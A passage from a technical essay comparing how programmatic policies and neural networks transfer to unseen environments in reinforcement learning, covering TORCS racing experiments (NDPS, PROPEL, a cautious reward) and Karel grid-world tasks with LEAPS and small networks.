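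Programs and networks are no longer similar when a task needs memory that grows with the size of the problem. A program can keep a list of every cell it has visited, however large the maze, while a network of fixed size has a fixed amount of memory. Rajabpour and colleagues built a maze task around this difference and kept it in both versions of their work. A network may also match a program's threshold closely over the training range but diverge from it on larger inputs, so an argument that the network class contains a good approximation of the program has to cover the test range too.

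### Discoverable and identifiable policies

Expressivity and discoverability resemble the two conditions that Inala and colleagues had used, realizability and identifiability. Realizability means the same thing as expressivity, but identifiability differs from discoverability. Identifiability requires that the class contain no policy that succeeds in training and fails elsewhere, whatever the training procedure. Discoverability allows any number of such policies in the class, as long as the training procedure avoids them.

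A class can therefore be identifiable without its good policy being discoverable. If only one policy in a huge class solves the training set, and that policy works everywhere, the class is identifiable, but the search may never find the policy. A good policy can also be discoverable in a class that isn't identifiable. For example, a language that contains both "repeat 3: move" and "while the cell ahead is clear: move" isn't identifiable from corridors of length three, but a learner that tries `while` loops first will still find the general program every time.

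The difference matters to anyone who has to decide whether to trust a trained policy. If a policy that solves the test always solves the training set too, discoverability is a product of two probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{test solved}) = \Pr(\text{training solved}) \times \Pr(\text{test solved} \mid \text{training solved}).$$

A method with factors 0.2 and 1 has the same product as one with factors 1 and 0.2, but the first method's bad runs show up during training, when an engineer can still discard them. Identifiability guarantees that the conditional probability is 1. Rajabpour and colleagues use nearly the same standard in their parking experiments, where a policy generalises "reliably" if learning the training setting is enough for it to solve the test setting. They found no neural policy that met this standard. It is weaker than identifiability because it ignores bad policies that training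 never returns. This makes it more suitable for networks, because a flexible network class will almost always contain some policy that passes training and fails elsewhere.

### Whether the two conditions explain anything

Explaining transfer by discoverability can easily become circular. If the only evidence that training can find a transferring policy is that the trained policy transferred, the explanation only restates the result. It could also be impossible to refute, since someone can always blame a failure on the training. Large networks satisfy the expressivity condition for most benchmarks, so the theory relies almost entirely on discoverability to explain whether they transfer.

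Expressivity doesn't have this problem, because we can establish it without training anything. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that optimal programmatic policies exist for two-dimensional grid worlds, in a language whose programs are built from subgoals, and puts upper bounds on their size. The proof constructs the policy using one algorithm that builds a tree of shortest paths and another that extracts a program from the tree. Setting a network's weights by hand would serve the same purpose.

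An explanation based on discoverability has to make predictions that can fail. The re-runs test some of these predictions by changing one feature of training and checking whether transfer improves as expected. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the reward for speed was making racing networks crash on new tracks, so they reduced that reward, and transfer improved. For the grid tasks, they chose the learning rate and other settings by return in the training environments, which lowers the risk that they tuned the networks to the test environments. These results are good evidence about particular rewards and inputs, but they don't provide a general method for predicting what a learner will discover.

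The preprint also makes the bolder conjecture that the racing programs of Verma and colleagues would stop transferring if the search could find programs with higher returns on the training tracks. On this view, the programs transferred because their search optimised them less well, and the restricted language helped mainly by keeping the car slow. Researchers could test this by running a stronger search over the same sketch and trying the faster programs on unseen tracks. Crashes would strongly support the conjecture, but if the programs still finished, the language would be helping in some way other than slowing the car.

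### Inputs, reward, network size and variety

Rajabpour and colleagues identify three factors that earlier comparisons did not control: the policy's inputs, its reward, and the size or type of the network. A fair comparison must also control the variety of the training environments.

The learned state machines typically test one variable at a time, whereas a network usually uses all its inputs. Rajabpour and colleagues argue that this exposes networks to spurious correlations, features that accompany the right action in training but aren't reliably connected to it. Suppose a robot should turn when it reaches a wall, and every training grid is 12 cells wide. The rules "turn at column 12" and "turn when blocked" produce the same behaviour in training, but only the second works in a grid 100 cells wide. A network that doesn't receive the column number can't learn the first rule.

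A defender of programs could reply that choosing the right inputs is part of what a language does, so a network given the program's inputs already uses part of the language. This is a fair point about where the knowledge of which inputs to use came from, but it also implies that a designer can supply that knowledge without a program. *Representation Learning for Out-of-distribution Generalization in Downstream Tasks* reports an experiment on networks alone, which used more than 10,000 reinforcement learning policies for tasks such as reaching and pushing objects to find out which properties of a learned input representation affect transfer.

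A policy can maximize its reward in training and still be a poor choice for new environments. AIhub's *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (2021) illustrates this with an agent that has to guess the label of an image. The best policy in training always gives the label it rates most likely. If that label is wrong for an unseen image, the policy keeps repeating it and gets a catastrophically low return. A policy that tried another label after each failure would score just as well on training images it had already learned, so the training return gives no reason to prefer it. A more cautious reward can provide one, but it also changes what counts as good behaviour, as when a slower car finishes more tracks but takes longer over each lap. A fair test therefore has to use the same reward for programs and networks.

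**Network size and type.** Larger networks can fit more accidental patterns in the training data, and networks with a learned memory are harder to train. On the grid tasks, a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, often failed to learn even the small grids with the limited view. The simpler network succeeded with 32 hidden units and its last action as an extra input. This suggests that a limited view wasn't enough by itself. The comparison is weaker evidence about size, because the two networks also had different kinds of memory, and Rajabpour and colleagues tried only 32 and 64 units for the simpler one.

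None of the three benchmarks included the test conditions in training. Each racing policy trained on a single track, the parking gaps were all wider than those in the test, and the grids had a fixed small size. The re-run of the grid tasks did vary the starting positions, though. For three of the five tasks, it used every possible placement of robot and goal. For the mazes, where that was impractical, it used five random mazes with the goal in every position. This coverage may explain some of the networks' success.

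Variety affects transfer by ruling out policies. Let $S(E)$ be the set of policies in the class that solve every environment in $E$. Adding environments can only shrink this set:

$$E \subseteq E' \;\Rightarrow\; S(E') \subseteq S(E).$$

If some policy in the class succeeds in every environment, training on enough well-chosen environments can rule out the policies that would otherwise pass training and fail elsewhere. For example, adding a five-cell corridor rules out "repeat 3: move", which would pass in any number of three-cell corridors.

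In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) found a similar pattern in language models that learned to combine small program functions. The models generalised after training on a handful of examples that allowed no shortcut, while ten times as many examples that allowed one made no difference. The models learned from written examples, so this is only indirect evidence about control.

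### Networks trained on many environments

Evidence for networks also comes from beyond the three re-runs. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. Its networks overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still overfitted somewhat with 16,000. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to the 16 games of Procgen and found that closing the generalisation gap could take as many as 10,000 levels. Both papers drew training and test levels from the same distribution, so they measured how much variety a network needs to interpolate.

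Robotics researchers vary the physics instead. In domain randomisation, the simulator changes quantities such as friction, mass and object size between episodes, so that the real world looks like one more variation. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, widened the ranges automatically as the policy improved. Run on a real hand without further training, the network completed 60% of attempts on scrambles needing 15 face rotations and 20% on the hardest scrambles, which needed 26. A conventional algorithm chose the rotations and the network carried them out, so the failures were in manipulation, and longer sequences gave the hand more chances to drop the cube.

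Transfer does not always require randomised physics. The policies in *Representation Learning for Out-of-distribution Generalization in Downstream Tasks* moved from simulation to a real robot without randomised physics or fine-tuning, which again suggests that a good input representation can help policies transfer.

More recent projects vary the task or the robot's body. In *Kinetix* (presented in 2025), Matthews, Beukman and colleagues trained a network on tens of millions of generated two-dimensional physics tasks. The goal was always to bring two marked shapes together while keeping one of them away from a third kind. Without further training, the network solved some unseen tasks designed by people. Fine-tuning it on a task improved its performance considerably, so it still left many tasks unsolved without fine-tuning.

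In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) generated about 1,000 walking robot bodies with different shapes, joints and numbers of legs. Training on more bodies improved control of unseen ones, and helped more than collecting more data on a small fixed set. Their best policy also transferred to real robots, including a quadruped and a humanoid. These results support the argument about $S(E)$ more directly than the video game results do, because the study separates the effect of more data from the effect of more distinct environments.

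Training on examples that vary along one dimension may do little to help a model generalize along another. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested language models on shortest-path problems and varied the map and the length of the problem separately. The models transferred well to unseen maps but consistently failed on longer problems. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but didn't raise the limit set by the training data's coverage, and extra computation at test time didn't fix the failures on longer problems. These were language models rather than controllers, but the failure resembles the one that Inala and colleagues wanted state machines to avoid. Adding longer training problems would presumably raise the limit, but it might not produce a rule that works at any length.

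### Programs can have varied training too

All of this shows that networks can transfer when their training is varied enough, but not that they transfer better than programs, which can also be trained in varied environments. A search can score each racing program on twenty tracks instead of one, and a distillation method can collect its teacher's actions under many settings of gravity and friction. The argument that extra environments remove bad policies applies to any class of policy. The Occam bound even favours short programs, because they need fewer environments before their training scores become informative.

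Varied training has drawbacks for programs, though. A search that tries candidates one by one has to run each in more environments, unless it can reject bad ones early. As variety increases, a small class of programs may also no longer contain one that solves every environment. A short program may be able to control one type of robot leg, but a program for a thousand different bodies could need so many cases that it is no longer compact or readable. A large network has more capacity to handle such differences.

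The language may have to change too. Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* that domain-specific languages are labour-intensive to create and may not transfer to new domains. Lelis, who worked on both versions of the re-runs, is a co-author. A designer who rewrites the language for each new family of environments supplies knowledge that a network would have to learn from data, and a comparison that counts only training environments would leave out that work.

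## Race tracks: program structure or slower driving?

The racing experiments are among the earliest evidence that programs transfer better than networks. Each policy trains on only one track and then drives on others. The experiments use The Open Racing Car Simulator (TORCS), which provides readings from up to 89 sensors and takes five controls (accelerator, brake, clutch, gear and steering). Verma and colleagues used a practice mode that leaves out race strategy, such as when to stop for fuel. Their 2018 policies read 29 sensors and set the accelerator and steering. The 2019 policies also set the brake.

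### How NDPS copies a network into a program

The 2018 method, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), looks for a program within the sketch of PID controllers and if-statements. Searching by reward alone is difficult, because a small change to a program can change its reward erratically. NDPS therefore uses a neural policy as a teacher:

1. Train a network on the track with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a standard reinforcement learning method for continuous controls such as steering.
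2. Let the network drive one lap, and record the sensor readings and the network's actions.
3. List short program templates with blanks for the numbers, and fill in the blanks so that each program imitates the recorded actions. Race the closest imitators and keep the one with the highest reward.
4. Let the current program drive a lap. Compute what the network would have done at every point the program reached, and add these answers to the record.
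5. Try programs with a similar structure, refit their numbers, and switch to the one closest to the network. Return to step 4 until the reward stops improving.

"Closest" means the smallest total disagreement between the program $e$ and the network $e_N$ over the recorded histories of sensor readings $H$:

$$d(e, e_N) = \sum_{h \in H} \lVert e(h) - e_N(h) \rVert.$$

Step 4 is needed because a program that strays slightly from the network's driving line soon reaches positions that the network never reached on its own lap. Without this step, the search found no program in twelve hours that could finish a lap. Without a network to imitate, the search found a slow program for the easier of two training tracks (2:07 a lap, against 1:02 for the full method) and none for the harder one.

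The search allows up to five nested if-statements, but when two programs' lap times are within a second of each other it keeps the one with fewer. On Aalborg, the harder training track, it returned this policy, here in simplified notation:

```
steering     = 0.97 (0 - pos) + 0.05 sum(0 - pos) + 49.98 (previous pos - pos)

target       = 0.44 if -0.001 < pos < 0.001, else 0.40
acceleration = 3.97 (target - rpm) + 0.01 sum(target - rpm)
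               + 48.79 (previous rpm - rpm)
```

The variable `pos` is the car's position relative to the centre line, `rpm` is the engine speed on the sensor's scale, and each sum covers the last five readings. The first formula steers the car back towards the centre line. The second holds the engine speed near 0.40, or slightly higher when the car is almost exactly in the middle. The if-statement improves lap times only slightly. When Verma and colleagues allowed only programs without one, the lap time rose from 1:01.56 to 1:01.60 on the easier track and from 2:39 to 2:45 on Aalborg.

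Neither formula contains information about the road ahead, so the program can't slow the car before a bend and can't have stored the bends of its training track. It works much like cruise control, so whether it completes a new track should depend mainly on whether the car can take the sharpest bend at the set speed. The search tuned that speed to the training track, with engine-speed targets of 0.64 and 0.60 on the easier track and 0.44 and 0.40 on the harder one.

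### The 2018 transfer tests

Verma and colleagues tested each policy on two unseen tracks of similar difficulty to its training track. The programs finished all four test tracks and the networks crashed on all four. According to Rajabpour and colleagues, these results come from only three models of each kind. After zero successes in three attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 71% at the usual 95% confidence level.

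The networks also drove a long way before crashing. On Ruudskogen they averaged 3,232 metres, almost a full lap of the 3,274-metre track. On the other three tracks their averages ranged from 1,608 to 1,902 metres.

The programs drove more smoothly than the networks on the tracks where they had trained. The standard deviation of the programs' steering commands was 0.13 on the easier track and 0.25 on Aalborg, compared with 0.60 and 0.90 for the networks. The programs also drove farther with faulty sensors. Verma and colleagues randomly blocked the readings for engine speed and track position, which they chose because the programs depend on them. With a 50% chance of blocking, the programs covered 1,976 metres on the easier track and 1,477 on Aalborg before crashing, while the networks covered 21 and 71.

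The choice of sensors should have favoured the networks, which had 27 others to rely on. But driving a familiar track with damaged inputs is a different problem from driving a new track with working sensors. A network trained without missing readings may steer violently when one occurs, regardless of how it would handle an unfamiliar bend.

### PROPEL and its hand-written starting point

A program that imitates a network also inherits its teacher's failures. In a 2019 comparison with 25 seeds per track, Verma and colleagues found that NDPS programs crashed on their own training tracks in exactly the same share of seeds as the networks they imitated. The shares ranged from 24% to 92%. Their new method, PROPEL (from the paper's title, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*), lets the program and the network take turns:

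1. Start with a program $\pi$. In the main experiments this was a simple PID controller that the researchers had written by hand.
2. Hold the program fixed and use DDPG to train a network $f$ that corrects it, so that the combined policy $h(s) = \pi(s) + \lambda f(s)$ drives better. The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction.
3. Search for a new program that imitates $h$, again letting each candidate drive and adding the right actions for the places it reaches.
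4. Return to step 2 with the new program.

Step 3 is a projection: it looks for the member of the program class $\Pi$ that lies nearest to the combined policy,

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \lVert \pi - h \rVert^2.$$

The search only approximates this minimum. Verma and colleagues prove that, if the cost is a convex function of the policy, these approximation errors don't accumulate from round to round. The theorem covers how well the programs perform in training, not on new tracks.

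PROPEL trained two classes of policy: programs in the PID language and decision trees whose branches end in numerical commands. Each policy trained on one of five tracks and then drove on the other four, giving 20 pairs of training and test tracks. The table shows the median lap time in seconds over 25 seeds, in the order program / tree / DDPG network. A cross means that the policy crashed for more than half of the seeds.

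| Trained on | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | – | 124 / 95 / × | × / × / × | × / × / × | × / × / × |
| E-Road | 102 / 84 / 92 | – | × / × / × | × / × / × | × / × / × |
| Aalborg | 201 / 111 / 91 | 228 / × / × | – | 217 / × / × | × / × / × |
| Ruudskogen | 131 / 154 / × | 135 / × / × | × / × / × | – | × / × / × |
| Alpine-2 | 222 / × / × | 231 / 276 / × | 184 / × / × | × / × / × | – |

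The programs finished 10 of the 20 pairs, the trees 5 and the networks 2. Verma and colleagues write that PROPEL's transfer "still leaves much room for improvement". No policy trained on another track finished Alpine-2.

The count of 10 against 2 exaggerates the difference in transfer, because DDPG mostly failed to learn two of the training tracks. It crashed in 68% of seeds on Ruudskogen and 92% on Alpine-2, and a network that can't drive the track it was trained on is unlikely to finish another. Without the eight pairs where the policy was trained on one of those two tracks, the programs finished 5 of 12, the trees 3 and the networks 2.

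The scoring also affects these 12 pairs. A lap time appears in the table only if at least 13 of the 25 seeds finish, and the 25 include seeds that never learned the training track. On Aalborg, 15 networks and 22 programs learned to complete a lap. If only those seeds can finish on other tracks, a lap time requires at least 13 of the 15 networks (87%) to transfer, but only 13 of the 22 programs (59%).

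PROPEL also had a considerable head start because it began with the hand-written controller, while the DDPG networks had no such controller to start from. The controller never crashed on any of the study's five tracks in any seed, but it was very slow. It averaged between 34 and 38 km/h and took 313 seconds to lap G-Track, compared with 94 seconds for PROPEL's trained programs. Training made the policy much faster but left it able to finish only half of the unseen tracks.

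Another experiment partly shows how much the result depends on this start. When PROPEL began with a DDPG network instead, its programs crashed in 68% of seeds on Ruudskogen and 92% on Alpine-2, the same rates as DDPG. So the language alone was not enough to learn those tracks. A closer comparison for transfer would give the network the same help, for example by keeping the combined policy $\pi + \lambda f$ and testing it on unseen tracks without turning it back into a program.

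### Halving the reward for speed

To test whether the programs transferred because they drove slowly, Rajabpour and colleagues changed the networks' reward, which at each step is

$$r = \beta\, V_x \cos\theta - |V_x \sin\theta| - V_x |d|.$$

Here $V_x$ is the car's forward speed, $\theta$ its angle to the track and $d$ its distance from the centre line. The first term rewards progress along the track, and the other two penalise moving sideways and driving off-centre. The earlier experiments used $\beta = 1.0$. Rajabpour and colleagues lowered it to 0.5 and call this version the cautious reward.

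The effect is easier to see once the speed is taken outside a bracket. For a car moving forwards,

$$r = V_x\,\big(\beta\cos\theta - |\sin\theta| - |d|\big).$$

Whenever the bracket is positive, going faster increases the reward. A car on the centre line that points straight ahead has a bracket of $\beta$, so speeding up increases both rewards. Now suppose the car is at an angle of 10 degrees and its distance from the centre line is 0.3, where the edge of the track is at 1. The bracket is then 0.51 under the original reward and 0.02 under the cautious one, so speeding up still increases the original reward substantially but adds almost nothing to the cautious one.

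Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 networks on G-Track-1, the easier track of the 2018 study, and 15 on Aalborg. The networks kept all 29 sensors. The table gives average lap times, with the number of successful networks in brackets.

| Track | NDPS program | Network, $\beta = 1.0$ | Network, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 (13 of 30) |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crash at 1,608 m | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
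| E-Road | 1:51 | crash at 1,902 m | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 (4 of 15) |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crash at 1,688 m | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crash at 3,232 m | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

Of the networks that learned G-Track-1, 76% transferred to G-Track-2 and 69% to E-Road. All four that learned Aalborg transferred to both of its test tracks. These results show that a network trained on one track can drive on another, and that a policy doesn't need to be limited to two sensors to transfer in this task.

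The percentages are much lower when they include the networks that never learned to drive. Of all 30 seeds, 33% finished G-Track-2 and 30% finished E-Road. On Aalborg, 4 of 15 (27%) did. Under PROPEL's scoring rule, the cautious networks would get a cross in every cell, even for their own training tracks. The four successes out of four are also consistent with a true transfer rate of about 40%.

The cautious reward may have made learning less reliable. In the 2019 study, 60% of DDPG networks learned to complete a lap of Aalborg with the original reward, compared with 27% here with the cautious one. But the two studies used different implementations, so the reward may not be the cause. PROPEL is the safer choice for someone who can train only one policy, because at most 16% of its programs crashed on any training track.

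The comparison between rewards is also imperfect, because Rajabpour and colleagues trained the cautious networks themselves but took the results for $\beta = 1.0$ from the 2018 paper. Their training settings included a small L1 penalty, a regulariser that pushes weights towards zero, and this or some other difference in implementation could have helped the cautious networks. Chance is a less likely explanation. If the reward made no difference, the probability that all three original networks would be among the failures is about 4% for G-Track-2 and 6% for E-Road. Training new networks with $\beta = 1.0$ and everything else unchanged would show whether the reward was responsible.

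### Does speed explain the difference?

On their project page for *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, Rajabpour and colleagues attribute the improvement to the car's lower speed. PROPEL's results can also be used to check this, because they cover three kinds of policy on the same tracks. Each average training speed is the track's length divided by the median lap time, and the number after it is how many of the four unseen tracks that kind of policy finished.

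| Trained on | Programs | Trees | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 122 km/h, 1 | 146 km/h, 1 | 146 km/h, 0 |
| E-Road | 98 km/h, 1 | 148 km/h, 1 | 131 km/h, 1 |
| Ruudskogen | 95 km/h, 2 | 99 km/h, 1 | mostly crashed |
| Aalborg | 63 km/h, 3 | 85 km/h, 1 | 92 km/h, 1 |
| Alpine-2 | 53 km/h, 3 | 58 km/h, 1 | mostly crashed |

The programs were slower than the trees on every training track and finished at least as many unseen tracks, which fits the slow-driving explanation. The hand-written controller's results fit it too, since it was slower than anything in the table and never crashed. Among the programs alone, the slowest also transferred to the most tracks, but this is less informative because the slow programs trained on difficult tracks, which left easier ones for testing.

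But speed does not explain everything in the table. On Alpine-2, the trees were only 5 km/h faster than the programs, but they finished one unseen track while the programs finished three. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, since 36% of the trees crashed on Alpine-2 itself, compared with 16% of the programs. On G-Track, the trees and networks drove at the same speed, but only the trees transferred to E-Road. Again, more network seeds than tree seeds failed in training.

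The 2018 results contain stronger evidence against slower driving as the explanation. The NDPS program lapped G-Track-1 in 1:01, compared with 1:17 for the cautious network, and still finished both test tracks. Its average reward per time step, which both it and the original network were meant to maximise, was 115.3, or 97% of the original network's 118.4. The original network crashed on both test tracks, so a small loss of reward on G-Track-1 accompanied a large gain in transfer. On Aalborg the program earned only 77% of the original network's reward, so slow driving is a more plausible explanation for its success there.

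Lap time is a crude measure of caution because the risk of a crash depends on the speed in the worst bend. A car that drives at a steady pace can have the same lap time as one that speeds down the straights and brakes for the corners. The NDPS program is built to drive steadily, holding its engine speed near a fixed target. It could therefore finish a lap faster than the cautious network without entering the sharpest bends any faster. Speed recordings from each bend would show whether this happened.

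If the program's structure led to its steadier driving, the two explanations would be compatible. The language makes steady driving easy to express, and steady driving helps the car survive unfamiliar bends. This would give the regulariser argument some support on these tracks. But the cautious networks show that changing the reward can also produce transfer, at least in the seeds that learn.

The cautious reward may help by keeping cars closer to the centre line as well as by slowing them down. As the bracket shows, it penalises a poor position on the track more heavily relative to progress. A car in the middle has more room for error when it meets an unexpected bend. Putting a speed limiter on networks trained with the original reward could separate the two effects. If they then finished the test tracks, lower speed alone would be enough.

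### Would faster programs crash too?

Rajabpour and colleagues did not test their conjecture that better-optimised programs would stop transferring, but the two earlier studies allow a small comparison. PROPEL's programs lapped Aalborg in a median of 147 seconds, compared with 159 seconds for the 2018 NDPS program. Both methods' programs finished Ruudskogen, but on Alpine-2 the slower NDPS program finished while more than half of the PROPEL programs crashed.

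This is what the conjecture predicts, though the evidence comes from a single pair of tracks. The 2018 result used three models and the 2019 result used 25 seeds, and PROPEL used a simplified language and also controlled the brake. The program from G-Track-1 counts against the conjecture, because it was already within 3% of the network's reward and still transferred. A search that closed the remaining 3% might find a program that doesn't transfer, but nobody has shown that the language contains one.

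A policy that can sense a coming bend could transfer without slower laps, by driving fast on the straights and slowing down only where it needs to. The NDPS program above can't do this because its two sensors can't detect a bend in advance. A network with suitable sensors might learn to do it from several varied tracks, but the two original studies and the re-run trained each policy on only one track.

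*Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, 2026) reports that one policy, trained on varied cars in the high-fidelity simulator Gran Turismo 7, generalised reliably to cars it had not seen. The policy receives no explicit description of the car and has to adapt from experience. The study varied the car instead of the track, so it doesn't show how a TORCS network would handle an unfamiliar bend.

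## Grid worlds: the program or its limited view?

The racing networks that transferred kept all 29 of their sensors, so they don't show what a policy gains from observing less. The experiments with Karel, the robot on a grid, give more direct evidence. A Karel program has five tests: whether the cell ahead, to the left or to the right is clear, and whether the robot's own cell does or doesn't contain a marker. The last two are opposites, so a program can distinguish only $2^4 = 16$ situations. It can't read the robot's position or the size of the grid. The robot has five actions (move, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker, put one down), and the language combines them using `if`, `while` and `repeat`.

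A network can receive the whole grid instead. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave one of their networks 16 yes-or-no values per cell, or 2,304 inputs for a 12×12 grid. They trained their policies on small grids and tested them on 100×100 grids in five tasks.

| Task | Training grid | What the robot has to do | Return |
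|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 12×12 | Climb stairs to a marker | 1 for success, −1 for leaving the stairs |
| Maze | 8×8 | Find a marker in a random maze | 1 for success |
| TopOff | 12×12 | Add a marker wherever the bottom row has one, and finish at its right end | Cells handled correctly before the first mistake, plus a bonus for the finish |
| FourCorner | 12×12 | Put a marker in each corner | ¼ per corner, 0 if any marker is misplaced |
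| Harvester | 8×8 | Pick up a marker from every cell | Share of markers collected |

### How LEAPS finds a program

Trivedi and colleagues call their method LEAPS (Learning Embeddings for Latent Program Synthesis). It first learns a latent space in which each program is a point and programs that behave alike lie close together. It then searches this space for a program that solves the task.

1. Generate 50,000 random programs without reference to any task, and use 35,000 of them for training.
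2. Train an encoder that turns a program into a vector of 256 numbers, and a decoder that turns the vector back into a program. The training objective favours decoded programs that match the original's text and its behaviour on random grids. A third network learns to act out each program from its vector alone, which also pulls programs with similar behaviour together. The programs `repeat 2: move` and `move; move`, for example, should end up close to each other.
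3. For a new task, choose a starting vector and add random noise to get a population of 16 to 64 vectors. Decode each one and run the program from ten random starting states.
4. Average the vectors with the highest rewards, and sample the next population around that average. Stop when the task stays solved for ten rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds.

For StairClimber, a program of this kind is enough:

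```
while there is no marker here:
    turn left; move; turn right; move
```

The repeated sampling in step 4 matters a lot. When Trivedi and colleagues replaced it with the best of 64 random vectors, the return on StairClimber fell from 1.00 to 0.18. The latent space may matter less, since Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis later got better results by searching programs directly (*Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, 2024).

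Two design choices in LEAPS favour programs that work on grids of any size. The random generator picks `while` 15% of the time and `repeat` 3% of the time, so most loops in the decoder's training programs stop at a condition instead of after a fixed count. LEAPS also limits programs to 45 tokens (words of the language). When Trivedi and colleagues raised the limit to 100, the programs for TopOff and Harvester became long lists of actions with few or no loops. Some of the preference for general programs therefore comes from the generator and the length limit, and a different search in the same language might not favour them.

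### A corridor with a misleading coordinate

A limited view can stop a robot from learning to turn at a fixed column instead of at a wall, and a small invented corridor shows why. The robot has to walk to the end of a corridor and then turn, and every training corridor is seven cells long. Let $x$ be the number of the robot's cell, and let $c$ be 1 if the cell ahead is clear and 0 if it is blocked. In training, $x = 7$ exactly when $c = 0$, so two different programs get a perfect score:

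```
if x = 7: turn, else: move
if c = 0: turn, else: move
```

In a corridor of 12 cells, the first program turns five cells too early and the second still works.

The same thing happens with the smallest possible network, a single unit that turns when its score is positive. With the score $x - 6.5$ it turns at cell 7 in any corridor, and with the score $0.5 - c$ it turns at the wall. A network that receives both inputs can mix the two rules:

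$$\text{score} = 0.5\,(x - 6.5) + 2\,(0.5 - c).$$

This network makes no mistakes in the seven-cell corridor. In the longer corridor, the agent walks past cell 7 because the way ahead is clear, but by cell 9 the first term outweighs the second and the agent turns.

A policy that has no memory and sees only $c$ can't make this mistake, because it has only two decisions to make, one for a clear cell and one for a blocked cell. The training corridor contains both cases, so a policy that succeeds there has both decisions right and will succeed in a corridor of any length. This is true whether the policy is an if-statement or a network with a million weights. In Inala and colleagues' terms, this class of policies is identifiable from one corridor. A policy that sees $x$ must decide separately for each cell, and training determines only the first seven decisions.

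The condition about memory is necessary, because a program such as `repeat 6: move` uses no observations and still fails in a longer corridor. A recurrent network could count its steps in the same way. A policy that remembers only its last action can't count to six, because after the first step its input is the same in every cell until it reaches the wall.

People write counting programs too. Trivedi and colleagues asked programmers who had never used the language to improve LEAPS's programs with three to five edits. One edited program for FourCorner earned the full return:

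```
repeat 4:
    repeat 9: move
    put marker; turn right
```

The outer cells of a Karel grid are walls, so the program's `repeat 9` moves the robot from one corner of a 12×12 grid to the next. On a 100×100 grid, the robot would put its first marker in the wrong place and score 0. Writing `while the cell ahead is clear` instead would have counted as the same number of edits. Still, a reader can see the 9 in the program and question it, which is harder to do with a number stored in a network's weights.

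### Results on 100×100 grids

Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small fully connected network the results of the same tests a Karel program can run, plus the network's own last action. The table shows each policy's average return on the training grid and then on the 100×100 grid. The first four rows are from the 2021 study, with five seeds each, and the last is from the re-run, with 30 seeds.

| Policy | StairClimber | Maze | TopOff | FourCorner | Harvester |
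|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS program | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.45 → 0.00 |
| Decision tree, limited view | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.69 → 0.10 | 0.30 → 0.03 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.51 → 0.04 |
| Recurrent network, limited view | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.32 → 0.02 |
| Fully convolutional network, whole grid | 1.00 → −0.20 | 0.97 → 0.01 | 0.28 → 0.01 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 0.46 → 0.02 |
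| Small network, limited view and last action | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

Both studies also include a standard convolutional network that sees the whole grid and scores between 0.00 and 0.01 on every large grid. That network accepts only one grid size, so Trivedi and colleagues had to retrain it from scratch at 100×100. Its scores show that it couldn't learn on a large grid, but they aren't evidence about transfer. The fully convolutional network is the better comparison because it can run on a grid of any size without retraining.

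In four of the tasks, all 30 small networks solved every large grid that Rajabpour and colleagues tested them on. This implies, with 95% confidence, that at least 88% of such training runs would transfer. The evidence is much stronger than in the racing re-run, where most seeds never learned to drive.

On their project page for *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, Rajabpour and colleagues write that these networks "perform better than LEAPS". The table supports this for TopOff and FourCorner, but LEAPS transferred poorly only on TopOff. There it had learned most of the task on the small grid, then lost three quarters of its return on the larger one. On FourCorner, LEAPS lost nothing when the grid grew and scored lower only because it had learned the small grid less well.

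The TopOff program failed in much the same way as the counting programs in the corridor. The bottom row of the small grid has three markers on average, and the program that LEAPS found tops off markers three times. A row of 100 cells will usually have many more. The language can express a simple loop that would have solved the task by moving forward and adding a marker wherever there is one, but the search returned a program with a fixed count.

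Every policy failed on Harvester. The LEAPS program for it is a list of actions with no loops. A list of 45 tokens can collect at most about 22 markers, which is more than half of the 36 on the small grid but only 0.2% of the 9,604 on the large one. Trivedi and colleagues hand-wrote a program with nested loops that solves the task, so the language can express a solution, but they found that this program was longer and more complex than most of the programs LEAPS had trained on.

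Rajabpour and colleagues stopped each large Harvester test after 10,000 steps. Collecting a marker takes one step to pick it up and one to move on, so if every cell holds a marker, as in the original task, even a perfect policy could score no more than about 0.52. The small network scored 0.04, far below that, so the time limit is not the main reason it failed.

### What else changed in the re-run

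A limited view can't fully explain the re-run's success, because the 2021 recurrent network also had one but failed on four of the five large grids. Both networks learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but they differed in several ways.

| | Recurrent network (2021) | Small network (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Karel's tests | Karel's tests and the last action |
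| Memory | Learned | The last action only |
| Hidden units per layer | 100 | 32 |
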